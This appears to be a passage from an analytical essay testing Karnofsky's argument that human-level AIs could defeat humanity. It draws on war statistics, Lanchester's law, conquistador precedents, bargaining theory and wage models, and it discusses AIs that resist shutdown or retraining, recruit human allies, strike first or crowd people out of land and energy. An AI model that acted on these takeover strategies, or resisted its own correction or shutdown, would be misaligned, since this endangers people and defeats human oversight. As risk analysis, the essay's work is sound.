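This strongly supports the view that AIs need people, but it is weaker evidence against Karnofsky's argument, because extinction is much harder to achieve than defeat. If AIs held every survivor captive, humanity would be defeated but not extinct. The study also mostly considered the threats one at a time, though it acknowledged that an attacker might combine them and that a society devastated by one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

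A critical response on LessWrong, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, calls the study's main conclusion "vastly overconfident" because the study leaves out much of what worries leading AI scientists. It also suggests that AIs could steal money and hire people for tasks they couldn't do themselves. That is a good answer to the claim that AIs can't act without bodies, but it doesn't solve the problem of maintenance, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people it had hired.

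## Would a larger, richer AI population fight, and would it win?

Karnofsky's last premise is that a population with human skills can defeat humanity once it rivals humanity in size and resources. Past wars are the best available test of this, and they suggest that size and resources help but often don't decide the winner. Even AIs that could win might not choose to fight, because war destroys things that both sides want.

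### How often the stronger side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Arreguin-Toft examined 200 wars since 1800 between very unequal sides. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if that side still had at least five times the power of the weaker one. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a side with a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent would qualify.

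The stronger side won 71.5% of these wars, but the weaker side did better in each successive period:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

In the second half of the 20th century, even a very large advantage in people and soldiers predicted the winner no better than a coin toss. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs would only have to match humanity in numbers, which would give them no such advantage. Equal numbers are therefore a poor basis for predicting which side would win.

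Arreguin-Toft argues that the combination of strategies the two sides choose matters more than their initial power. A guerrilla force that avoids large battles, for example, can make its enemy's tanks and aircraft much less useful.

Numbers may matter more in a fight for survival than they did in these wars. The North Vietnamese and the Afghan mujahideen won by outlasting superpowers that could give up and go home, and they didn't have to conquer the United States or the Soviet Union. People couldn't go home from a war over the Earth, so they would have more reason to keep fighting. AIs would also need to do far more than outlast their enemy to defeat humanity in Karnofsky's sense.

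There is better evidence that wealth helps in war. Across hundreds of battles from 1898 to 1987, soldiers from the more developed economy regularly outperformed the same number of soldiers from the poorer one. But developed countries had factories that could make weapons and soldiers who could use them. An AI population that owned mostly chips and software would first have to turn its wealth into drones, missiles or human allies.

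### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a mathematical argument for the importance of numbers around the time of the First World War. Let *A* and *B* be the number of fighters left on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the number of enemies that each of their fighters puts out of action per minute. The losses are then:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

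The sides are therefore evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*², so doubling a side's numbers helps as much as making each of its fighters four times as effective.

Suppose 1,000 fighters face 500, and every 100 fighters on either side disable one enemy per minute. At first, the larger force disables ten enemies a minute, or 2% of the smaller force, while the smaller force disables five, or 0.5% of the larger one. If these rates per fighter hold, the larger force wipes out the smaller one and still has about 866 fighters. The smaller force starts out losing its strength four times as fast, so each of its fighters would have to be four times as effective to make the fight even.

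The law assumes that every fighter can shoot at any enemy. If each can fight only one opponent at a time, as in a hand-to-hand battle along a narrow front, the smaller force needs to be only twice as effective.

Applying the law to AI also requires counting fighters rather than copies. A billion copies that control 10,000 drones have 10,000 fighters. To match 40,000 equally good drones on the human side, they would have to make each of theirs 16 times as effective. Better piloting might achieve some of that, but once every drone had a good pilot, another billion copies wouldn't help much.

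Real battles don't offer much support for Lanchester's law. In *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?*, a post for the Dupuy Institute, Woodford (2018) discusses the political scientist Stephen Biddle's view that no way of predicting military outcomes has proved itself. According to the post, nobody had found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Biddle also called the record of predictions based on how armies use their forces "poor". So neither a count of AIs nor a plausible story about their tactics justifies much confidence about who would win.

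### Small forces that beat empires

If numbers decided wars, a few hundred Spaniards could not have brought down the largest empires in the Americas. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, described three such campaigns:

| Commander | His own force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | about 500 men in 1519 | the Aztec empire, with several million people | defeated the Aztecs at their capital in 1521 |
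| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | the Inca empire, which was much bigger | captured the emperor at their first meeting; Spain fully controlled the region by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | usually about 1,000 men | rich states around the Indian Ocean | controlled strategic ports by 1513 |

Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains these conquests. Steel, horses and gunpowder helped in the Americas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico.

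He suggests that the rest of the explanation is the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century building forts and seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The invaders' opponents had never faced such an enemy and often misjudged what it would dare to do.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with a tiny share of the world's resources and only moderately better technology and cunning. He thinks the war might be between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group could win, and its advisers could end up in charge. The attackers wouldn't have to be fully united. Cortés fought an army that his own governor had sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought each other, but both conquests still succeeded.

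#### Local allies

Cortés won the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards made up about 1% of an army that may well have been as large as its enemy's. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 Spaniards without allies would each have needed to be 6,400 times as effective as a defender to match 80,000 of them.

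Numbers still mattered in Mexico, but Cortés got them by recruiting people who already hated Aztec rule. The East India Company did something similar in Bengal in 1757. It won the battle of Plassey, and gained great power over the province, after the commander of the ruler's army changed sides with many of his troops.

AIs could look for allies among governments, rebels or companies that thought AI help would bring them victory. The Spanish recruited local allies in this way when they conquered the Americas, then betrayed them and took control of them too. But modern governments know this history, and many people already distrust AI, so AIs might find it harder to recruit allies once their aims were clear.

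#### Disease

Smallpox and other diseases from Europe killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas. A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that these diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. If so, the conquests are a poor guide to what a small force can do against a healthy society.

Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after its emperor was dead and Cortés had fled the city. The disease also killed Cortés's allies, and a huge army still defended the capital. He thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the invaders could exploit. He later read several history books and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

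His best evidence against the disease explanation is Afonso, who benefited from neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso took ports instead of whole empires, and he had better ships and more support from home. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. So none of the three cases shows a small force conquering an entire empire without help from disease, although Cortés had made considerable progress before disease arrived.

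#### What human-level AIs would lack

The conquistadors are stronger evidence that conquest doesn't require superior numbers than that AIs would win. They had more experience than their opponents, and no AI would have experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might make up for that lack of experience, but the AIs in Karnofsky's argument aren't more intelligent than people.

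AIs might instead gain an advantage from speed, round-the-clock work or copying their best strategist. Those advantages would then matter much more to the outcome than whether there were 100 million copies or 5 billion. Another reader asked why small organisations don't take over countries today, and suggested that the leading powers might punish any that tried. AIs would also face governments that could help each other, whereas the Aztecs and Incas could not.

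### Why both sides might prefer a deal

An AI population that could win a war would still have to decide whether fighting was worthwhile. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war when war wastes resources they could have divided between them. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains, he answered that states may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

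In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He thinks they could go to war without a government of their own, for example by fighting a civil war inside existing countries. He leaves out AIs vastly stronger than people, because they would lose so little in a war that they might have no reason to bargain.

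Suppose people and AIs are competing for resources worth 100. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 and give the winner the other 80. Each side therefore expects to get 40 from fighting (0.5 × 80). Any agreement that gives the AIs between 40 and 60, and people the rest, leaves both sides at least as well off as war would. (Goldstein gives a formula for this range that would shrink it to a single point here, but his argument works with the correct range.)

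The theory doesn't require a fair division. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72 from war and people would expect 8. The two sides could still agree on a division that gave people between 8 and 28. So a stronger AI population has a reason to demand more, but not necessarily to attack.

#### When the sides misjudge each other

Overconfidence can make a deal impossible. Suppose people and AIs have 100 to share, but a war would destroy 20 and leave 80 for the winner. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, so together they would demand 112. If each side puts its chance at 60%, each expects 48 and they can still agree. In this example, deals become impossible once both sides think their chance is above 62.5%.

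Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. Some governments may have attacked despite poor odds because they expected even worse odds later, but a record this bad suggests that many misjudged their chances.

Goldstein expects a war between people and AIs to be even harder to predict. People can't easily infer from test scores how an AI would perform in a war, and no such war has happened. Developers also can't reliably see how an AI reaches its decisions. Both sides might bluff, and people who regard AIs as obedient tools might not take them seriously enough to negotiate.

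But uncertainty about who would win leads to war only if the two sides disagree and at least one is overconfident. If both are equally unsure, they may each put their chance at about 50% and make a deal. AIs trained on human writing might share people's estimates more than Goldstein assumes, though they might also share people's overconfidence.

A deal is easier to reach when war would be more destructive. If fighting would destroy half of everything, even a side certain of victory would expect to end up with only half of what exists now, so two such sides could agree to an equal split. But this requires both sides to care about the destruction. A war that killed many people but spared the data centres might do AIs very little harm, unless they still needed those people to keep the electricity running.

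#### Keeping a war limited

Even enemies can gain by agreeing on limits, such as leaving cities alone. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often base that confidence on obvious boundaries, such as coastlines, national borders or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Such boundaries work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and some of their data centres are in human cities. A biological weapon could kill people without harming AIs.

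Goldstein's suggestions include giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, and publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, so that people could threaten a proportionate response. The territory might make a war less total, but it would also give AIs the safe base they need in Karnofsky's scenario, which might make it easier for them to start one.

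### Trade as a reason for peace

Today's laws give companies little reason to bargain with AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AIs are property, so a company can turn one off or retrain it whenever it likes. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that knows this and wants to achieve its own goals has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company or a government a reason to act faster.

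Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which attacking takes the place of defecting.

Punishing AIs that misbehave wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose. A promise never to switch AIs off wouldn't be credible as AIs became more powerful, and it would benefit the AIs only at people's expense. A peace contract between humanity and AIs would be worthless, because the victim of an attack might not survive to enforce it.

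Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then, for example, sell people a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power for its own use. Courts can enforce contracts of that size. Each exchange makes both parties better off, and billions of exchanges could make continued peace worth far more than a quick victory.

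This depends on people still having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they would, possibly even after AIs became better than people at every job. If an AI could earn $100 an hour designing medicines, it would gain by paying a person $10 for an hour's work that it could do itself in half an hour, because it could earn $50 in that half hour.

The calculation is less reassuring if AIs could take over a factory or data centre instead of paying its owner. For the AIs to stay peaceful, future trade with people would have to be worth more to them than whatever they could seize, minus their losses from fighting. That seems plausible while people own most of the computers and do most of the physical work, but less so as the AIs build their own industry.

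Property rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but they would also let AIs keep their earnings and buy more hardware, which could help them grow strong enough to fight. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights wouldn't remove every way a catastrophic conflict could start, and they consider giving AIs legal duties as well.

### Promises from a side that keeps growing

The most serious objection to peace through bargaining is that an AI population might grow too fast for its promises to be credible. If software keeps improving at recent rates, the population could grow roughly tenfold a year. Suppose its strength grows at the same rate, starting at a ninth of humanity's, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. The AIs' chance would rise from 10% to about 92% in two years. Real wars are much less predictable than this formula, but such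 a rapid change would worry any government that noticed it.

Consider a version of the bargaining example with resources worth 100 now and another 100 in two years. The AIs have a 10% chance of winning a war today and a 90% chance in two years. A war today would destroy 20 in each period, and the winner would keep the remaining 160. These are the possible outcomes:

| Choice | People expect | AIs expect |
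|---|---|---|
| War now | 144 | 16 |
| An equal split of the later resources, with people taking all of today's | 150 | 50 |
| The best deal for people that the AIs would still keep in two years | 128 | 72 |

Both sides prefer the equal split to war. But in two years the AIs could expect 72 from fighting, so they would no longer accept 50. People could then keep at most 28. Even if the AIs gave them everything today, people would get 128 in total, less than the 144 they expect from fighting now.

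People would therefore attack first, although peace could leave both sides better off. Even if the AIs sincerely offered peace, people would still have a reason to refuse. AIs that expected the attack might try to strike first, even if their odds of winning were poor.

Historians and political scientists have explained several real attacks this way. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the view that Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from becoming stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to a country that might attack a rival about to develop superintelligence. Such a war would also leave people divided, as Cortés and Pizarro's opponents were.

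Some agreements would themselves change the balance of power. AIs would become stronger if people allowed them to improve themselves, and weaker if the AIs accepted a reliable off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, since even a smaller concession would shift power.

#### What could make a promise credible?

Slower growth in AI capabilities would make war less likely. In the example, peace can be at least as good for people as war if the AIs' later chance of winning stays at or below 70% and people negotiate the best possible terms. This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how quickly AI capabilities increase. He also cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents may be able to adjust their agreements if power shifts gradually. Sudden jumps are more dangerous because they leave no time to adjust.

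Trade could also make a good agreement possible, but it can't ensure that people get one. Suppose peaceful trade would add 50 to the later resources and a war would end that trade. The AIs would still insist on at least 72, but people could now keep up to 78, for a total of 178, which is better than war. However, people's own chance of winning would by then be so low that they might have to accept as little as 8.

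AIs that depended on people would have another reason to keep their promises. If an attack would shut down their power stations, they would expect much less than 72 from it. That protection would disappear as robots replaced the people who ran the stations.

People also have to notice the danger in time to act on it. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs behave well until they can win, so people who underestimate them have no reason to attack early. By the time the AIs' strength is obvious, both sides may prefer an agreement that leaves people with 8% to 28% of the world's resources. The AIs would then have gained most of the resources without a war, but they wouldn't have defeated humanity in Karnofsky's sense.

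## Could AI crowd people out of resources without attacking?

AIs could also end up with most of the world's resources by outbidding people for them. If AI workers produce more than people do from the same land and energy, they or their owners can pay more for both. Food and electricity could then become too expensive for people who live on their wages.

### Comparative advantage and the living wage

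A common answer is that people will always have useful work to do. Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that this holds even if AIs are better than people at every task. His argument relies on comparative advantage, which means being good at one job relative to the other jobs one could do. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than AIs at everything.

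Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that pays a person for work it could do faster itself. In Smith's example, AIs would be better doctors than people, but they leave medicine to people because the same computing power earns more from engineering. Smith adds that making AI more plentiful doesn't remove this effect, because a richer society will find more valuable things for AI to do.

The theory predicts that both sides gain from trading, but not how much. Anton Korinek points out in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek* that it doesn't predict terms good enough for both sides to make a living.

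Suppose a plot of land can feed one worker, who produces 10 units of goods a day. The same plot could instead power ten AI workers, who produce 10 units each. If computers cost nothing, the AIs' owner could pay up to 100 units a day in rent, while the human worker could pay at most 10. Because of comparative advantage, somebody would still gain by hiring the worker, but the worker's pay wouldn't cover their food.

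Whether the rent rises that far depends on the number of computers. Suppose there are 1,000 such plots. If there are only enough computers for 5,000 AI workers, the AIs fill 500 plots, and the owners of the other 500 can't charge more than 10 because only people are left to rent them. Once there are enough computers for more than 10,000 AI workers, the AIs' owners compete for every plot, and the rent rises towards 100.

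Smith accepts this condition. A shortage of computing power protects human jobs because it limits only AI, but AIs and people both need energy. He compares people to horses, which were still good at pulling things after the car arrived but lost out because their stables and care took city land and human time. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith wrote that the real economic danger of AI is that it could take too much land and energy, and he called for laws to limit how much data centres use. He thinks computing power may stay scarce anyway, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

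Chips are scarce today, which supports Smith's argument for the next few years. But the world's stock of AI chips more than doubles every year, so scarcity may not protect people for long. The ten-to-one ratio in the example may also be too low. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land might supply 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough for 10 to 20 AI chips, which could run 100 to 200 AI copies by Karnofsky's figures.

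Solar panels work in deserts, so AI companies would have cheaper places to build than good farmland. People near data centres might face higher electricity bills long before AI made food scarce.

### What economic models predict for wages

#### Wages that follow the price of computers

Hanson's example of the uploaded contract lawyer, whose copies drive down pay across the profession, covers only one job, but his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models a whole economy. In the model, wages rise while computers do only a few jobs, because the computers make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can replace people in most jobs, investors keep buying them until an extra machine worker earns only enough to justify its cost. Human wages then fall as fast as the price of computers.

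With computer prices halving every two years, Hanson's model economy doubles in size every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The effect on people depends on what they own. Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year and can also spend $2,000 a year from investments while keeping a constant share of all the capital in the economy:

| Years after machines start replacing people | Wages | Spending from investments | Total |
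|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| 3 | $17,700 | $8,000 | $25,700 |
| 6 | $6,250 | $32,000 | $38,250 |
| 9 | $2,200 | $128,000 | $130,200 |

This person's income would halve before recovering, and someone with no investments would be left with $2,200 a year. Hanson's assumption about computer prices is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for recent years, which implies the price halves about every 2.3 years. But he also assumes that manufacturers can produce machine workers instantly. Shortages of chips and electricity would slow the fall in wages and the growth in output.

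#### Too many workers for the available land and machines

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AIs that can replace people in all work, including physical work. He starts with a standard formula for an economy's output, *AL*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

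wage = *aA* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, a tenfold increase in labour with no new capital cuts wages by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to where they started. Wages could therefore crash if AIs multiplied much faster than people could build factories, roads and other equipment.

In the long run, wages are limited by resources that investment can't increase, such as land. Suppose labour's exponent is 0.6, capital's is 0.3 and land's is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow tenfold on the same land, wages fall by about 21%. If both grow a thousandfold, wages halve. Better technology can make up for this, but Barnett argues that it can't improve forever. Even if productivity grew by only 1% a year, it would be about 10^129 times higher after 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

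Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. In the example with land, a thousandfold expansion only halves wages, and a doubling of productivity would cancel that out. So the risk within 20 years comes mainly from AIs multiplying faster than other capital. The formula fixes land's share of income at a tenth, however scarce land becomes, so wages could fall sooner if AIs and people competed for something with no good substitute.

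Economists haven't established Barnett's conclusion. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would greatly speed up growth and reduce the share of income that goes to workers, but could raise or lower wages. The effect on wages depends partly on how important natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve.

#### Paying people for the computing power they save

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. (Pascual Restrepo is an economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing but is always limited. Employers then won't pay a person more than computers would cost to do the same work. If one chip can do a worker's job and rents for $3 an hour, the worker can earn at most $3 an hour. If companies have bid the chip's rent up to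 $90 an hour, the worker may earn as much as $90. A chip shortage would therefore support wages as well as enrich chip owners.

Restrepo finds that the total wages of all workers would be at least as high as before AI. To prove this, he imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to. In an efficient market, moving them can't increase total output, so they must already add at least that much outside the zone and be paid for it.

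But workers' share of total income would fall towards zero. In Restrepo's model, that share can't exceed workers' share of total computing power, counting both people and AI chips. Suppose it takes 10^15 FLOP/s to match one person. The world's 5 billion working-age people would then count as 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, over 100 times as much as the AI chips projected for the end of 2026. If the chip stock kept growing 2.3-fold a year, workers' maximum share of income would fall to about half in six years and to about 1% in a little over 11. Electricity shortages would probably slow the fall.

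Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production needs other limited resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them, as the worker does in the land example. He expects AI to reduce the problem by expanding the supply of energy and other inputs.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. They think scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth. They also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Even if workers as a group earned more than they would have without any AI, many could earn less than they do now.

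#### When AIs are buyers too

In most of these models, machines work and people own them. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) instead treats people and AIs alike. Both supply labour, use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and need something in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

If the AIs aren't very productive, each one takes resources that people could have used. If they are more productive, an economy with some AIs can support more people than one with none. But nothing in the model makes the economy settle at the point that is best for people. AIs could keep accumulating resources because they are more productive or more willing to save. Korinek shows that an economy with only machines is possible.

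Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, considered two ways people could be crowded out of resources. Rich people might use technology to make themselves far more intelligent, or superintelligent machines might separate from humanity. In both cases, according to the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the more intelligent group would eventually take so much of the scarce resources that most people would fall below subsistence. Both cases involve more than human-level ability, but an AI that only matched people could still outbid them if it needed less land and energy to do the same work.

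### How people could live without good wages

Someone who owns the plot in the land example does much better. They can rent it out for 100 units a day, ten times what they could produce by working, or keep it and grow their own food. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has debated the subject with Hanson, relies on this point in *What the Future Holds*. He expects machines to vastly outnumber people and earn only enough for their own upkeep, while people live far above subsistence because they own land and other assets.

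Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, similarly expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this conclusion. Barnett had already stressed in his work for Epoch AI that he was predicting low wages, not starvation, since people could also live on welfare or charity.

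#### Sharing the income

Many people own no land and few shares, so this reply depends heavily on governments. Suppose 500 people live among the 1,000 plots and own none of them. Feeding them takes 500 plots, which could otherwise earn half the rent. If better farming lets each plot feed ten people, 50 plots are enough, and the cost falls to 5% of the rent. Growth could therefore make protecting people much cheaper, as long as it improves the production of food and other necessities as well as AIs.

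Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the proceeds. Korinek lists regular payments that cover subsistence, and policies that steer technology toward helping people. He also suggests a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights over scarce resources.

The restriction matters because people might otherwise sell. Suppose investments return 50% a year while the economy grows by 40%. An owner who reinvests four fifths of the return keeps a constant share of the economy's wealth. An owner who spends half the return gets 25% richer each year, but their share falls by about two thirds in ten years. They could buy far more manufactured goods than before and still be outbid for land by AIs, or AI owners, that spend less. Taxes can have a similar effect, since a payment that buys enough food this year may not buy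 enough next year if land prices have risen.

#### Work that people want other people to do

People may prefer that humans do some work even if machines can do it equally well. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where audiences pay partly to see human struggle and achievement. Restrepo thinks such preferences could weaken if a machine were much better, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch.

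Work that only people can do could support human wages even if it were a small part of the economy. In Hanson's model, if 5% of income keeps going to people for such services, their wages rise with the economy, which still doubles every 27 months. But the owners of capital have to want those services. Rich people might pay other people to cook, teach or perform for them. If AIs owned most of the wealth, they might not.

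Much depends on whether AIs can own property. While people own all the AIs, an AI boom mostly moves income from workers to other people, whom a government can tax. If AIs keep their own earnings, as Salib and Goldstein propose, trade might prevent conflict, but AIs could also become permanent competitors for land. A government could limit this by barring AIs from owning scarce resources or taxing such ownership heavily.

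### Would property and votes still protect people?

These replies depend on courts enforcing people's property rights and governments responding to voters. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that current trends and incentives could be enough to make people gradually lose influence over society's main systems, even without hostile AIs or a single transformative advance in AI abilities.

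Companies and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its taxes from wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If most of its revenue comes from data centres, it has a stronger reason to look after the data centres than the people. Unpopular rulers have also had to worry that workers would strike or soldiers would refuse orders, and AIs that did both jobs would remove that check. Restrepo also writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that nobody would miss their work in the world he models.

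People might hand over much of this power themselves. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that companies will let AI make decisions in order to cut costs and gain customers. A company that insists on slower human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. They expect the pressure to be strongest in the military. In their account, AIs can take over key decisions without being conscious or hostile. People would be in trouble if the AIs' objectives conflicted with theirs, for example over how much energy to use for computing.

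*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford to meet their basic needs. It classes this kind of risk as unintentional, involving many AIs and no single decisive event. Protecting people would therefore depend in large part on managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

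The weakest step in this argument is from losing economic importance to losing legal rights. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments pay them generously and take their votes seriously. But those governments still depend on other people, who expect to be pensioners one day. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, because much of their revenue comes from oil rather than from their citizens' work. Some Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little say in government, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work, though even oil states need people to run their armies and ministries.

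Smith is more optimistic. He thinks most governments would limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners before they let people starve, and that a few AI owners with robot armies are unlikely to overthrow those governments. But he notes that markets have sometimes sent essential resources to richer people elsewhere. Historians think, for example, that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. India's rulers didn't answer to Indian voters, so the example supports both his confidence in democratic governments and the worry about what happens without them.

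*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give governments time to pass taxes and property rules while people still had the power to demand them. But the pause would also have to slow the spread of existing AIs, since companies can keep replacing workers and managers without a more capable model.

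AI owners may become too powerful before AIs do. Thompson and colleagues warn that these owners could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer be paid according to what they produce. The people who most needed a tax on computing power would have the least influence over whether it passed. Owning assets early is therefore more valuable to them than a promise of later payments, because a government can cancel payments more easily than take back assets that millions of people already hold.

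### Evidence from work in 2026

We can't yet tell from wages and jobs who is right about human-level AI. In Hanson's model, automation raises wages until machines can replace people in most jobs, so wages could still crash later even if they are good today. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after adjusting for inflation, despite decades of automation. But during that time, people were still needed for the work machines couldn't do.

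AI research in 2026 shows signs of both stages. OpenAI's researchers still have to supervise their agents closely, so the agents depend on human skill. But the researchers are also willing to give up colleagues to keep the best agents, which suggests that agents can already replace some people. These researchers work for a company that sells AI, so they are a poor guide to employment in general.

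Many jobs may be slower to change. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision systems, which interpret images, could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. The price of reaching a given test score with AI has recently fallen much faster than that, but cheaper models don't cut the cost of fitting cameras and reorganising a workplace by as much.

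In Restrepo's model, wages should adjust gradually if computing power is the main limit, as companies automate one task after another. If better AI methods are the main limit, pay in an occupation could drop suddenly when AI learns the last difficult task in that occupation. A clearer sign of his end state would be wages across many occupations rising and falling with the price of computing power while the economy kept growing.

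### How is this different from defeat?

People who lose their jobs, or most of their share of the world's wealth, aren't defeated in Karnofsky's sense, and they might even live better than before. But if they can no longer afford food, the result could be as deadly as a war.

Crowding people out also requires less of the AIs than attacking would, because they don't have to share a goal, trust each other or hide a plan. They could all obey their owners and still leave other people unable to pay for land and energy. Catching AIs that plot against people would therefore not prevent this, but taxes and property rules might. People would also get more warning than they would of an attack, since they can see prices and wages change, but they would have to act while they still had political power.

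In an extreme case, crowding people out could differ very little from defeating them. Hungry people would probably not respect property rights that kept them off the land, so someone would have to keep them out by force. If human owners ordered AIs to do this, people would be using AIs against other people. If AIs owned the land and guarded it against everyone, they would be containing humanity by force, which Karnofsky counts as defeat, even if they had bought all the land legally.
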